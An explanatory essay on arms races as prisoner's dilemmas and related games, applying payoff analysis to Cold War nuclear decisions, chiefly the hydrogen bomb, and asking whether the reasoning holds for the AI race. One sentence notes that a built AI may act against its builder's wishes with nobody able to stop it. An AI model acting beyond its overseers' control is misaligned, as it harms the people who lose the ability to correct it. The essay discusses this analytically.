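# Arms races and the prisoner's dilemma: when building weapons is the best choice whatever the rival does, and whether the argument holds for AI

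## What does it mean to say that a state should build whatever its rival does?

An arms race is a contest in which rival states build up their weapons, each responding to what the other has or may soon have. The standard example is the nuclear build-up of the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. People now also use the term for the competition to build very powerful artificial intelligence (AI), between companies and between countries, especially the United States and China.

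One argument comes up again and again in such contests, and it takes only a few lines:

- If the rival builds the weapon, we must build it too, or we will be at the rival's mercy.
- If the rival holds back, we gain by building, because we alone will have the weapon.
- The rival will do one or the other. So we should build.

This arms-race argument is attractive because it makes the rival's plans irrelevant. A state doesn't have to work out whether the rival's promises are sincere or a spy's report is accurate, because it should build either way. But the argument works only if building is the better choice both when the rival builds and when it doesn't, and these are separate factual claims. A government could dread lacking a weapon that its rival has, yet see little use in being the only one to own it. That fear is a reason to build if the rival builds, but not if it doesn't.

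People who make the argument about AI tend not to separate the case where the rival builds from the case where it holds back. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes two examples. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a treaty on the most powerful AI would be unstable, because each side would be tempted to break out first and would also fear that the other would do the same. This covers both cases, since the temptation is what a state gains by building first and the fear is about what happens if the rival does. The commentator Hunter Ash, writing in 2026, relied almost entirely on the fear. If the other side builds in secret and its AI works as intended, Ash argued, "They win and you lose." That may well be right (Ash makes an exception for when disaster is much more likely than not), but it covers only the case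 where the rival builds. For the case where the rival holds back, Ash offers little more than the phrase "Winner takes all".

### The argument in numbers

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Writing the argument as a game makes each of its claims explicit. Katja Grace, who studies the risks of AI, gave a small example in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). Two players, here states A and B, each have ten units of wealth and choose either to build weapons or to hold back. Building costs one unit. A state that ends the round with more weapons than the other takes all ten of the other's units.

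That gives four possible outcomes. Each cell below shows A's payoff, then B's. A payoff is a number for how good or bad the outcome is for that player.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
| **A builds** | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

Suppose B holds back. If A holds back too, nothing happens and A gets 0. If A builds, it uses up 1 and takes 10, for a net gain of 9, so A should build.

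Now suppose B builds. If A holds back, it loses everything it has and gets −10. If A builds, the two sides have equal weapons, nobody takes anything, and A loses only the 1 it spent on weapons. So A should build in this case too.

Building beats holding back by nine units in either case. Game theorists call this a dominant strategy, a choice that is better for a player whatever the other player does. B faces the same numbers and reasons the same way, so both build and both end at −1. If both had held back, each would have ended at 0. They would have had the same wealth and been just as safe from each other, and they would have saved the two units they spent on weapons. Grace concludes that building is always the better move in a single round, and that "it's always better to get the hell out of this game".

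The outcome in which both build is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. If both hold back, either state can raise its payoff from 0 to 9 by building. If only one builds, the other can go from −10 to −1 by building as well. Once both have built, a state that gives up its weapons alone drops from −1 to −10. Both would be better off if neither built, since each would get 0 instead of −1, but neither state can bring that about alone.

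Four letters are standard for one player's payoffs in a game of this kind, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains where the letters come from. Game theorists usually write "defect" for building and "cooperate" for holding back.

| Letter | Name | Outcome for the player | Grace's game |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | temptation | builds alone | 9 |
| R | reward | both hold back | 0 |
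| P | punishment | both build | −1 |
| S | sucker's payoff | holds back alone | −10 |

In these letters, the claim about a rival that builds is P > S, and the claim about a rival that holds back is T > R. Together they make building dominant, and the arms-race argument needs nothing more. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if one further thing is true, namely R > P: each player would rather that nobody built than that everybody did. The full ordering is then T > R > P > S. The extra inequality does no work in the case for building. It is the reason to regret the result, and the reason the two sides might have something to negotiate about. (Without it, building can still be dominant, in a game that theorists call deadlock.)

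The argument depends only on the order of the payoffs, so it also works with other numbers. The philosophy teacher's essay has a gentler nuclear example, in which building lowers a state's payoff by 1 and a sole builder takes 2 from its rival, so the payoffs are 1, 0, −1 and −2. Anatol Rapoport, one of the early researchers on the game, used 10, 1, −1 and −10 in an essay also titled *Prisoner's Dilemma*.

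A small change to the story can break the argument. Suppose that A doesn't want B's wealth and wants only to keep its own. If A builds alone, it now pays for the weapons and gains nothing, so T falls from 9 to −1, while R stays at 0. A therefore does better to hold back if B holds back. If B builds, A still gets −1 by building and −10 by holding back. A's defence minister can truthfully say that A would have to build if B did, but building is not dominant for A. If B also wants only to keep its own wealth, the game is a stag hunt, in which each side wants to match the other.

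A in this position does need to know what B will do. If A knows that B will build regardless, A should build too. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the general point that one player having a dominant strategy can be enough to bring both to the bad outcome, provided the other player knows about it. But this argument differs from the one at the start because it adds a premise about the rival's intentions, which can be false.

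The political theorist S. M. Amadae (2015), in *Prisoners of Reason*, asks whether each player would still choose to build with a complete guarantee that the other was holding back. Someone in a true prisoner's dilemma would, whereas someone who builds only out of fear of being left defenceless would not. Amadae complains that teachers of game theory blur this distinction by reading the payoffs straight off the money or the years in prison, as if nobody could care about anything else. In a textbook case that Amadae discusses, from the philosopher Richmond Campbell, two prisoners who both keep silent go free with $1,000 each. If only one confesses, he goes free with $10,000 and the other dies slowly under torture. If both confess, both die quickly and painfully. Confessing is dominant for a prisoner who cares only about what happens to himself. But many people might not think an extra $9,000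 was worth a stranger's death. They would rank confessing alone (T) below mutual silence (R), so they would not be in a prisoner's dilemma.

Comparing A's payoffs within one column of the table also means holding B's choice fixed. Grace notes that this reasoning applies only if A's choice has no implications for what B does. If B will copy A, the outcomes 9 and −10 cannot occur. A then gets 0 if it holds back and −1 if it builds, so it should hold back.

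### From a RAND experiment to the nuclear standoff

People played the game before it was called the prisoner's dilemma. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a game with these payoffs a hundred times in a row. Flood and Dresher were mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked on military strategy after the Second World War. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they wanted to know whether real people would end up at what is now called the Nash equilibrium. The colleagues did not settle into unconditional defection. Flood and Dresher seem to have thought of the game as a counterexample to the idea that an equilibrium is the natural solution of a game, though people have since often cited it to show that arming is inevitable. In *Some Experimental Games*, Flood (1958) later reported six experiments and analyses on how well the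 theory fitted the way people actually play and bargain.

John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, read a draft of their report and objected that playing a hundred rounds with the same partner differs from playing once, because each player can punish the other for earlier moves. He described a strategy of holding back until the other side builds and then building forever. Two players who both follow it are in equilibrium if the game has no fixed end. With Grace's numbers, a state that builds against such a rival gets 9 in the first round and −1 in every later round, so by the eleventh round it has done worse than if it had held back throughout. Grace also describes an arms race as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, so the claim that building is dominant applies to a single round and does not automatically carry over to a rivalry that lasts for decades.

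Albert Tucker, a Princeton mathematician, invented the story of the prisoners for an audience of psychologists at Stanford. His notes date from May 1950. Police hold two partners in crime in separate cells. In Amadae's version, a prisoner who confesses while the other stays silent goes free, and the silent one serves ten years. If both confess, they serve five years each, and if both stay silent, they serve one year each. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both serve longer if both confess than if both stay silent. Rasmusen (2000), in *Chapter Introductions for "Readings in Games and Information"*, leaves open whether to credit the discovery to Tucker or to the two men who devised the payoff table. The name "prisoner's dilemma" first appeared in print in 1957, in a textbook by R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa.

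Amadae writes in *Prisoners of Reason* that nuclear weapons were the first concrete problem game theorists thought the prisoner's dilemma fitted. According to a later chapter, the economist Thomas Schelling used a prisoner's dilemma model in 1960 to defend mutual assured destruction, the policy of deterring a nuclear attack by keeping the ability to destroy the attacker in return. Schelling treated the dilemma as the worst case, reasoning that if peace could survive between rivals who each wanted supremacy, it could survive between milder ones. By the end of the decade, theorists were also using the game to study arms control. In *The Nuclear Arms Race*, Plous (1993) described a repeated prisoner's dilemma as traditionally the most common game-theoretic model of the Soviet-American arms race, but questioned how well it fitted.

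In Campbell's 1985 version, which Amadae reprints, two superpowers have signed a pact to disarm. The best result for the United States is to break the pact while the Soviet Union keeps it. Next comes disarmament by both sides, then mutual destruction, and last being the only one to disarm, "a fate worse than mutual destruction". Campbell says each side ranks breaking the pact first because it believes its own nuclear superiority would guarantee peace better than disarmament by both. A government can therefore prefer arming alone to mutual disarmament (T > R) for what it regards as purely defensive reasons. Knowing that a state is peaceful does not settle which game it is playing, because that depends on how it actually ranks the outcomes.

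### Two meanings of "race"

The word "race" can blur the same distinction between what people do and what is in their interest. It can mean that people are hurrying to get somewhere before each other, or that hurrying is their best move, even from a selfish point of view. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, points out that the first can be true without the second. Imagine a room full of chess champions playing chess furiously when all the prizes are for checkers. Playing chess is a mistake if they want the prizes, and their effort doesn't turn the event into a chess tournament.

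In Grace's other image, cities haul wooden horses through their gates, each determined to get one in before its enemies do. The horses might hold treasure or enemy soldiers. Everyone can see the neighbouring city pulling hard on its rope, but nobody can learn from that what is in the horse.

This matters because people use the existence of a race to justify going fast despite great harm to others, and to justify giving up on persuading the other side to slow down. Grace argues that both justifications hold only if the incentives are those of a race. Laboratories, budgets and warheads show that people are hurrying, but not that they face those incentives. They are some evidence of what people believe the payoffs to be, since people do not usually spend fortunes for no reason, but people can be wrong about the payoffs or about each other.

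So each inequality has to be tested separately. For past weapons, we can test them against the historical record, including what leaders on each side wanted and the occasions on which rivals agreed to stop. For AI, we have much less evidence. Grace's table also leaves out the possibility that what a state builds may act against the state's wishes, with nobody able to stop it. The table gives building alone a 9 on the assumption that the builder keeps control of the weapon.

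## When is building dominant, and is the result always a prisoner's dilemma?

Two rivals who both buy expensive weapons may end up no safer than before, but their arms race is a prisoner's dilemma only if the cost of the weapons falls within a certain range. One line of Game Theory 101's online lesson *Arms Races* omits this condition: "Because weapons are costly, constructing arms is a prisoner's dilemma." If a weapon is so expensive that neither side should want it, or so useful for other purposes that both would buy it even if the rival disappeared, the situation is not a prisoner's dilemma.

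### Splitting the payoff into four parts

To find the range, it helps to break a state's payoff into four quantities, none of them negative:

- k is the cost of building.
- g is the gain from being the only one to build.
- l is the loss from being the only one without the weapon.
- b is any benefit of building that doesn't depend on the rival, such as jobs in the shipyards or the weapon's use against some third country.

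If neither state builds, nothing changes, so R is 0. A state that builds alone gets g and b and pays k. If both build, their advantages cancel and each is left with b minus k. A state that holds back alone loses l. So:

T = g + b − k, R = 0, P = b − k, S = −l

The condition T > R now means that k is less than g + b, and P > S means that k is less than l + b, so building is dominant when k is below both. A prisoner's dilemma also requires R > P, which means that k is greater than b. The cost must therefore be low enough that each state does better by building whatever its rival does, but high enough that both would be better off if neither built.

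Grace's game has k = 1, b = 0 and g = l = 10. If the price of weapons rose from 1 to 9, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, though a more wasteful one. At a price of 11, neither side should build.

The table below starts from a prisoner's dilemma. Each later row changes one number in the first row and produces a different game.

| Game | k | g | l | b | T, R, P, S | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
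| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 7, 0, −3, −10 | k is above b, but below g + b and l + b |
| Deadlock | 3 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 12, 0, 2, −10 | k is below b |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 2 | 10 | 0 | −1, 0, −3, −10 | k is above g + b and below l + b |
| Chicken | 3 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 7, 0, −3, −2 | k is above l + b and below g + b |
| Harmony | 12 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −2, 0, −12, −10 | k is above g + b and l + b |

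In deadlock, the weapon is worth its cost even if the rival gets one too. Building is then dominant, because a cost below b is also below g + b and l + b. In harmony, holding back is dominant. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, gives the example of economists who think free trade is best for a country whatever its trading partners do. If everyone held this view, countries would trade freely without a treaty.

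The stag hunt comes from a story of Rousseau's. Hunters who surround a stag will all eat well if everyone stays in place, but if any of them leaves to chase a rabbit, the stag escapes. Nobody wants to leave unless he expects someone else to. In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Each wants the other to swerve, but a crash is worse than losing face. With the numbers in the table for chicken, a state should build if its rival holds back and hold back if its rival builds.

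If one state's gain is the other's loss, as in Grace's game, then g equals l, and two states with the same numbers cannot be in a stag hunt or a game of chicken. A stag hunt requires l to be larger than g, which is plausible for conquest, where the loser may lose its independence while the winner gets a resentful province. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, lists reasons why the winner's gain may be small: the land may lack raw materials, and the people may be costly to garrison or hard to assimilate. Chicken, in this simple version, requires g to be larger than l, so that a state would gain a lot by being the only one armed but could tolerate being the only one unarmed.

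Bertrand Russell compared the arms race to chicken, the drivers' dare, in 1957, and Rapoport turned the dare into a payoff table in 1965. In *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*, O'Neill (1990) uses these dates to argue against the common claim that game theory shaped early nuclear strategy, since strategists had mostly settled their doctrines by the time the table existed. Glenn Snyder's 1971 article on prisoner's dilemma and chicken models in international politics began as the first working paper of a research project on crises, whose archive, *The Deterrence Project*, also holds thirteen case studies.

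### What two states that both build might be playing

Suppose we see two states building and know nothing about what either wants. We can rule out Harmony, unless one of them has made a mistake. In Chicken, both can end up building if each expects the other to give way, but this is unlikely to last, because either would do better to stop once it was sure the other wouldn't. That leaves three games in which mutual building is an equilibrium.

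Two hypothetical questions would tell them apart. Amadae asks whether the state would still build if it had a complete guarantee that its rival was holding back. The second question is whether it would accept a ban that was certain to bind both sides.

| Game | Would build despite the guarantee? | Would accept the ban? |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | yes | yes |
| Deadlock | yes | no |
| Stag hunt | no | yes |

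The answers matter because the right policy is different in each game. In a stag hunt, both governments want the same outcome and lack only confidence in each other. In the table, if B builds, A is 7 better off for having built too (−3 instead of −10). If B holds back, A is 1 worse off for having built (−1 instead of 0). So A should build if it thinks the chance that B will build is above one in eight. If the payoff for being defenceless is −100 instead of −10, the threshold drops to about one in a hundred, and even a government that prefers peace will build on a faint suspicion. Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited is the strongest force pushing states to arm. In his version of the hunt, someone who will starve if he doesn't eat today is likely to go for the rabbit, even if he prefers venison and trusts his friends.

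Reassurance therefore helps a lot in a stag hunt. Jervis recommends inspection, and breaking one large commitment into a series of small ones, so that each side can see whether the other has kept its word before much is at stake.

In a prisoner's dilemma, reassurance is not enough. If A is certain that B will hold back, A still gets 7 by building, so an agreement has to change the payoffs. A penalty for cheating would have to cost A more than 7, or more than 14 if inspectors would catch a cheat only half the time. (In a long rivalry, the loss of future restraint can serve as the penalty.)

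In deadlock, no agreement is possible. With the numbers above, each side gets 2 if both build and 0 if neither does, so a perfectly enforced ban would leave both worse off. Oye argues that the word "cooperation" has no meaning here. If only one side has these preferences, there is still no deal, even if the other wants one. A government can still compete, or try to change the rival's payoffs by making the weapon more expensive or less useful. If it holds back in the hope of setting an example, the rival builds anyway and the government gets −10.

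In *Arms Races and Cooperation*, Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985) asked how well unilateral action, tacit bargaining and formal negotiation each reduce an arms race under different patterns of preferences.

### Deadlock as the rival explanation

Officials' arguments often leave out the information we would need to identify which game applies. Jervis reprints part of a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build one. The memorandum lists three outcomes. If only Britain built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost. If only Russia built, it would gain a considerable offensive advantage. If both built, the advantages would cancel, and Britain would have spent a lot of money to "be no better off than we are at present". The author still favoured building the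 railway, because that outcome was much better than letting Russia build alone.

As Jervis points out, the memorandum doesn't discuss the possibility that neither side builds. It directly establishes only that P > S. But the remark about money wasted implies that the author would have preferred no railways to two, so this wasn't deadlock, at least for Britain. It was a prisoner's dilemma if the defensive advantage was worth the cost even when Russia didn't build, and a stag hunt if it wasn't, but the author didn't say which. If it was a stag hunt, an understanding with Russia might have needed little more than a way to watch for construction crews.

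Theorists have tended to assume mistakenly that both sides would prefer restraint. Oye cites the political scientist Harrison Wagner's warning that his colleagues applied the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken too readily. An analyst who sees conflict should first consider deadlock, in which the two states have no shared interest in restraint, before asking why they failed to achieve something they both wanted. Gavin recalls with some astonishment in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis* that Jervis himself later argued that the security dilemma did not cause the Cold War.

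The warning is good, but it only helps us choose which hypothesis to test first. In a deadlock, at least one side would reject a ban even if it believed both sides would keep it. Showing this requires more evidence than the fact that both sides built.

A country can also be in deadlock without being hostile. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy to protect its shipping whatever Germany did, so b was large for Britain. But Jervis notes that a navy strong enough for that job was bound to threaten any other country with valuable trade or a coast to raid, so Britain's rivals would still face a large l even if Britain wished them no harm.

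### What changes the quantities for real weapons

Jervis's article is mainly about what makes the security dilemma mild or severe. The dilemma is that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. He concentrates on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and whether other states can tell weapons for attack from weapons for defence.

Attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to protect one's own. This raises l, because a state that falls behind may be overrun, and g, because victory is quick and cheap. Jervis asks how many dollars of defence it takes to offset one dollar that a rival spends on attack. Suppose it takes 50 cents, A spends an extra $100 million, and each side then responds to the other's latest increase. B adds $50 million, A adds $25 million, and their combined extra spending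 levels off at $200 million. If it takes $1.50, the additions are $100 million, $150 million, $225 million and so on, and they keep growing unless something outside the process stops them.

Telling defensive weapons from offensive ones also matters because the tables so far give a state only two choices, to build or to hold back. If it can buy something useful only for defence, it has a third, which lowers its own l without imposing any loss on the rival. Fortifications are the clearest example, since they can't advance into enemy territory. Russia's broad railway gauge worked similarly, because it complicated the supply of any army crossing the border, including Russia's own. When satisfied states can get by with purely defensive weapons, a state that buys other kinds reveals something about its intentions.

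Combining the two features gives what Jervis calls four worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacking and defensive forces look the same** | Doubly dangerous. States that only want safety buy the same weapons as aggressors, and striking first pays. | A security dilemma exists, but states with modest needs can all be fairly safe. Jervis thinks most of history was like this. |
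| **Attacking and defensive forces look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression can succeed. States get warning, because an aggressor has to buy different weapons. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states have no reason to buy weapons for attack. |

Offensive and defensive weapons are often hard to tell apart. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga said the difference depended on which end of the weapon you were looking at, and Jervis agrees that no simple definition works. For instance, Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive. Jervis still thinks some weapons are clearly offensive or defensive, even if many aren't.

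Leaders' beliefs about the technology affect their choices as much as the technology does. Jervis argues that Europe before 1914 had the technology for the doubly stable world, but its leaders thought attack had a great advantage and behaved as if they were in the doubly dangerous one. They greatly overestimated g and l.

Secrecy and lead time can matter just as much. A state that holds back alone suffers only until it notices what the rival has done and catches up. Suppose being the only one with the weapon gains a state 10 over ten years and loses its rival 10, but the rival can catch up in two years. If the advantage builds up evenly, g and l both fall to 2, which is below the building cost of 3, and the prisoner's dilemma in the first row becomes harmony without either side becoming more trusting. Jervis describes this as turning simultaneous choices into a game where a state can wait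 and see what the other does. In the American debate over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, the two sides disagreed about l. Opponents of the programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe. If a short lead is enough to destroy a rival, or if a state can build in secret until it is ready to strike, being able to catch up helps little.

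Some governments care about outdoing their rival as well as about their own payoff. We can model this by subtracting a fraction w of the rival's payoff from the state's own. The gain from building alone then becomes g + wl instead of g, and the loss from holding back alone becomes l + wg instead of l. In the stag hunt in the table, a state that builds alone gets −1 and leaves its rival with −10. If w is 0.2, the state values that result at −1 + 2 = 1, which is better than the 0 it gets if nobody builds. If both states think this way, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma once w exceeds 0.1. A state with w = 1 cares only about the gap between the two payoffs. Mutual building and mutual restraint both leave that gap at zero, so the state gains nothing from a treaty that replaces one with the other.

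A state can have this kind of concern without spite. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, models states whose arms influence how they settle disputed issues, even if nobody attacks. A state that falls behind in this model can expect worse terms, so g and l can be large even if no state plans conquest.

All four quantities can also change as an arsenal grows. Once each side can absorb any attack and still destroy the attacker, another hundred nuclear missiles may not help the side that builds them or hurt the side that doesn't. With g, l and b near zero, any positive cost makes holding back dominant. Jervis thought that missiles on submarines came close to this, because one side's submarine missiles could do little against the other's, so each side could build as many as it wanted without giving the other a military need to respond.

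Jervis considers two objections. The first is that other countries might read the number of missiles as a sign of power and resolve, so falling behind would hurt a country politically. The second is that the side with more missiles might wear down the other through limited strikes without provoking all-out retaliation. He replies that both objections depend heavily on what leaders believe, and that the United States could influence those beliefs by saying consistently that extra missiles were a waste and that no nuclear war would stay limited. He may be right, but then g and l depend on whether the Soviet Union and third countries believed the Americans.

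The benefit b is easy to overlook because it doesn't depend on the rival. It includes prestige and the interests of the companies and services that build and operate the weapons. Jervis expects restraint to be especially difficult where a military-industrial complex makes arms attractive in themselves. Winston Churchill, when he was in charge of the British navy, complained that small countries were buying great warships to play a part in world affairs, while Britain needed its own to survive: "It is sport to them. It is death to us." On his account, the small countries were building for b, while Britain was building for l. Urgent needs at home make building less attractive by raising k, because the government badly wants the money for something else.

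The four quantities leave out a harm that arises only when both sides build. Jervis thinks that the main harm from reacting sharply to a rival's weapons is usually the added danger of war and the lost gains from cooperation, rather than the money spent on weapons. Suppose that in the first row's prisoner's dilemma, mutual building adds a risk of war that each side counts as a loss of 8. P drops from −3 to −11, below the −10 for holding back alone, so building is no longer dominant and the game becomes chicken. A state that is sure its rival will build now does better to hold back. This doesn't necessarily make peace more likely, because each side also has a reason to convince the other that it will never back down. If each side counted the added risk as a loss of only 5, P would be −8, and building would still be dominant but the result would be worse for both.

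### When states choose how much to build

Real governments choose how much to build, and they choose again every year. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and meteorologist, described this with a pair of equations in 1919. In his model each state's arms grow faster the more its rival has, and more slowly the more it already has, since its people resist the expense. There is usually also a constant for standing grievances. If x is one state's arms and y is the other's, then:

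dx/dt = αy − φx + r

Here α measures how strongly the state reacts to its rival, φ measures how strongly the expense holds it back, and r is the grievance. The other state has an equation of the same form. If both states have the same values, and φ is greater than α, each settles at r/(φ − α) units of arms. With α = 1, φ = 2 and r = 10, each ends up with 10 units. If α rises to 1.5, each ends up with 20. If α is 2 or more, both arsenals grow without limit.

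In Richardson's equations, states react without making choices. The equations contain no payoffs, so they can't be used to work out whether either state would be better off if both stopped building. Jervis thinks the equations fit the years before 1914 well. But a stag hunt, a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock could each produce the same rising curves, so we can't infer from a good fit which game the states were in.

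O'Neill's survey includes an early model, by Selten and Mayberry in 1968, in which states choose how many weapons to buy. Two countries, A and B, buy weapons at a constant price and divide a prize in proportion to how many each has. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and a weapon costs 1. If B has 9 weapons, A does best with 21. If B has 64, A does best with only 16, and if B has 100, A does best to buy none. No amount is best whatever B does, so A has no dominant strategy. Yet both countries still end up worse off than they could have been, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In equilibrium each buys 25 weapons and gets half the prize, for a net gain of 25, when each could have had 50 if neither had bought any. An arms race can therefore hurt both sides even when building isn't dominant, and the two-choice table can make the case for building look simpler than it is.

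Unlike these models, *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011) lets a state choose when to use its weapons. In each period, two states decide whether to add a unit of arms. Each then sees what the other has done and decides whether to attack. Arms carry over from one period to the next. In the simplest version, an attack succeeds if the attacker has at least m times as many arms as the defender, so a low m favors the attacker. The winner takes over the loser permanently.

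Suppose an attacker needs m times the defender's arms to win. Two states that start with nothing will build until neither could win by secretly adding one more unit, which happens at the first whole number greater than 1/(m − 1). If m is 3, they stop at one unit each. If m is 2, they stop at two, because a state that secretly added a third would still have less than twice its rival's arms. They stop at three if m is 1.5 and at eleven if m is 1.1. The stopping point rises without limit as m approaches 1, and at m = 1 the race never ends. If a state can build twice as much before its rival notices, the arsenals at which they stop are also twice as large.

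In Fearon's model, both states would be better off if they could commit not to build, as in a prisoner's dilemma. The usual hope for arms control is that each side holds back because the other would otherwise resume building. Fearon argues that this fails at low levels of arms, because a conquered state can't retaliate. Talks can't bring the two states below a minimum safe level of arms unless they change something else, such as how quickly each state can detect the other's building. If neither state wanted the other's territory enough to pay for the weapons, that minimum would be zero.

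Expecting an expensive arms race can cause a war. Fearon gives an example using a version of the model in which more arms improve the odds of winning but don't guarantee it. Two equal states build three units each and then stop. If each extra unit counts for more in battle, the safe level rises to six units each, and two states with three or fewer would rather fight immediately at even odds than pay for the build-up.

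The results also change when the two states want different things, for example when one wants to expand and the other only wants to be left alone. The peaceful state has to arm to deter its rival, but if it is certain to arm, the expansionist has no reason to pay for weapons it won't be able to use. Each state would do worse by being completely predictable, so in equilibrium each builds with some probability. In one of Fearon's numerical examples, there is a nearly 99 per cent chance that the peaceful state builds one unit, the expansionist builds none, and the race ends there, so an observer who counted weapons would mistake the peaceful state for the aggressor. War follows in about one case in 500.

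## Were past arms races prisoner's dilemmas?

The United States and the Soviet Union both built nuclear weapons for forty years, which fits a prisoner's dilemma, a deadlock or a stag hunt equally well. To tell which it was, we need to know what each side wanted, what it thought the other wanted, and what happened when one of them held back. Historians know much more about the American side because they can read what advisers told presidents in secret, when nobody needed to impress voters or Moscow. They have seen far fewer Soviet papers of that kind.

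### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Some American physicists and officials, led by Edward Teller, wanted to respond with a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, then called the Super. It would use an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion and could be a thousand times as powerful. Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, told the others that a crash programme was "the way to stay ahead".

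The commission consulted its scientific advisers, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but none of the eight members present wanted to make that effort.

Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to commit unconditionally to not building the Super. They thought the danger to mankind outweighed any military advantage, so the United States should hold back if the Soviet Union held back. They argued that if the Soviet Union built the weapon anyway, America's large stock of atomic bombs would be about as good for retaliation as a Super. On this view, the cost k was enormous, the loss l from being the only one without the weapon was small, and holding back was dominant for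 the United States.

Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi wrote a separate annex. They too thought the weapon evil, but they proposed that the president invite other countries to join the United States in pledging not to build it. The pledge could work without inspectors, because nobody could be sure the weapon worked without testing it, and other countries could probably detect a test from a distance. If someone cheated, the United States would still have its atomic bombs.

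The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the American armed services, thought l was very large. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, quoted their reasoning in a 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books. They wrote that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon and the United States not to, and that American restraint would not stop others from developing it. This persuaded President Truman. On 31 January 1950 he met for seven minutes with the three officials he had asked for advice. According to an aide to the secretary of state, Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" Everyone nodded, and Truman said that in that case the United States had no choice.

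If building had been the dominant strategy, Truman would not have needed to ask. The chiefs claimed that P > S and predicted that the Soviet Union would build. Those two points are enough to justify building, but they don't show whether the United States would have wanted the weapon if the Soviet Union had held back. Strauss's wish to stay ahead is closer to a claim that it would have. Bundy points out that neither government ever asked the other whether there was an alternative.

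The chiefs' prediction was sound. Soviet physicists presented a report on fusion to a government committee in December 1945, according to Physics Today (1996). The Soviet government added a second team in June 1948, which included the young physicist Andrei Sakharov, according to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*. It had received detailed material from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb and spied for Moscow. Soviet leaders took this material as proof of an intensive American effort, according to Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*. But American work on the Super had never had a very high priority, so Soviet leaders were partly responding to a crash programme that did not yet exist.

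Sakharov, who became a leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later a dissident, did not think American restraint would have changed Stalin's mind. In a passage quoted in EncycloSearch's *Andrei Sakharov*, he wrote that Soviet leaders would have seen it either as "a clever feint" or as stupidity, and he thought they would have gone ahead either way. These are the two cases in the arms-race argument. If the Americans were bluffing, they were building in secret and the Soviet Union had to keep up. If they were being foolish, the Soviet Union could have the weapon to itself. If Sakharov was right, building was dominant for Stalin.

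Sakharov worked on the Soviet programme, but he took no part in Stalin's decisions and was writing decades later. In a memoir quoted in the American Institute of Physics' *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution*, he described his own position at the time as practically a mirror image of Teller's, so he may have been remembering his own attitude as much as Stalin's. But there is also little evidence that Stalin would have matched American restraint. Oppenheimer and his colleague James Conant hoped that such restraint would set an example, but Bundy found that neither ever gave a solid reason for expecting Stalin to follow it.

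Even if Stalin was certain to build, the United States could have held back safely if it had enough time to catch up. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, examined whether it did in his book *The Advisors* and his article *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, both from 1975. He imagined that the United States gave up the Super in 1950 but kept improving its atomic bombs, and that the Soviet Union ignored this restraint. In August 1953 the Soviet Union would have tested, as it did in reality, a bomb that drew part of its energy from fusion. York assumed that the United States would have detected the test and started a crash programme at once. He estimated that the programme would have taken about as long as the real one, or a little less, because the Americans would have had better computers and more theory.

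| First test of a full-scale hydrogen bomb | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| York's worst plausible alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

In the worst case, the two countries would have tested within months of each other. York thought this gap mattered little, because a country typically needs several years to go from a first test to a large number of weapons. The United States would also have had a 500-kiloton atomic bomb, slightly more powerful than the Soviet bomb of August 1953. In the case York considered most probable, the Soviet Union would have taken longer, because there would have been no American test in 1952 to show that a much better design was possible.

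Newer evidence makes this delay less likely. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) uses Soviet sources to argue that American experts were wrong to consider the 1953 bomb a dead end. It seems to have helped its designers find their own version of the successful American design. By August 1955 they also had an enlarged version of the 1953 bomb ready to test, with a predicted yield of 1.8 megatons. It used about four times as much nuclear explosive as the better design, but it would have given the Soviet Union a very powerful weapon that year even without that design.

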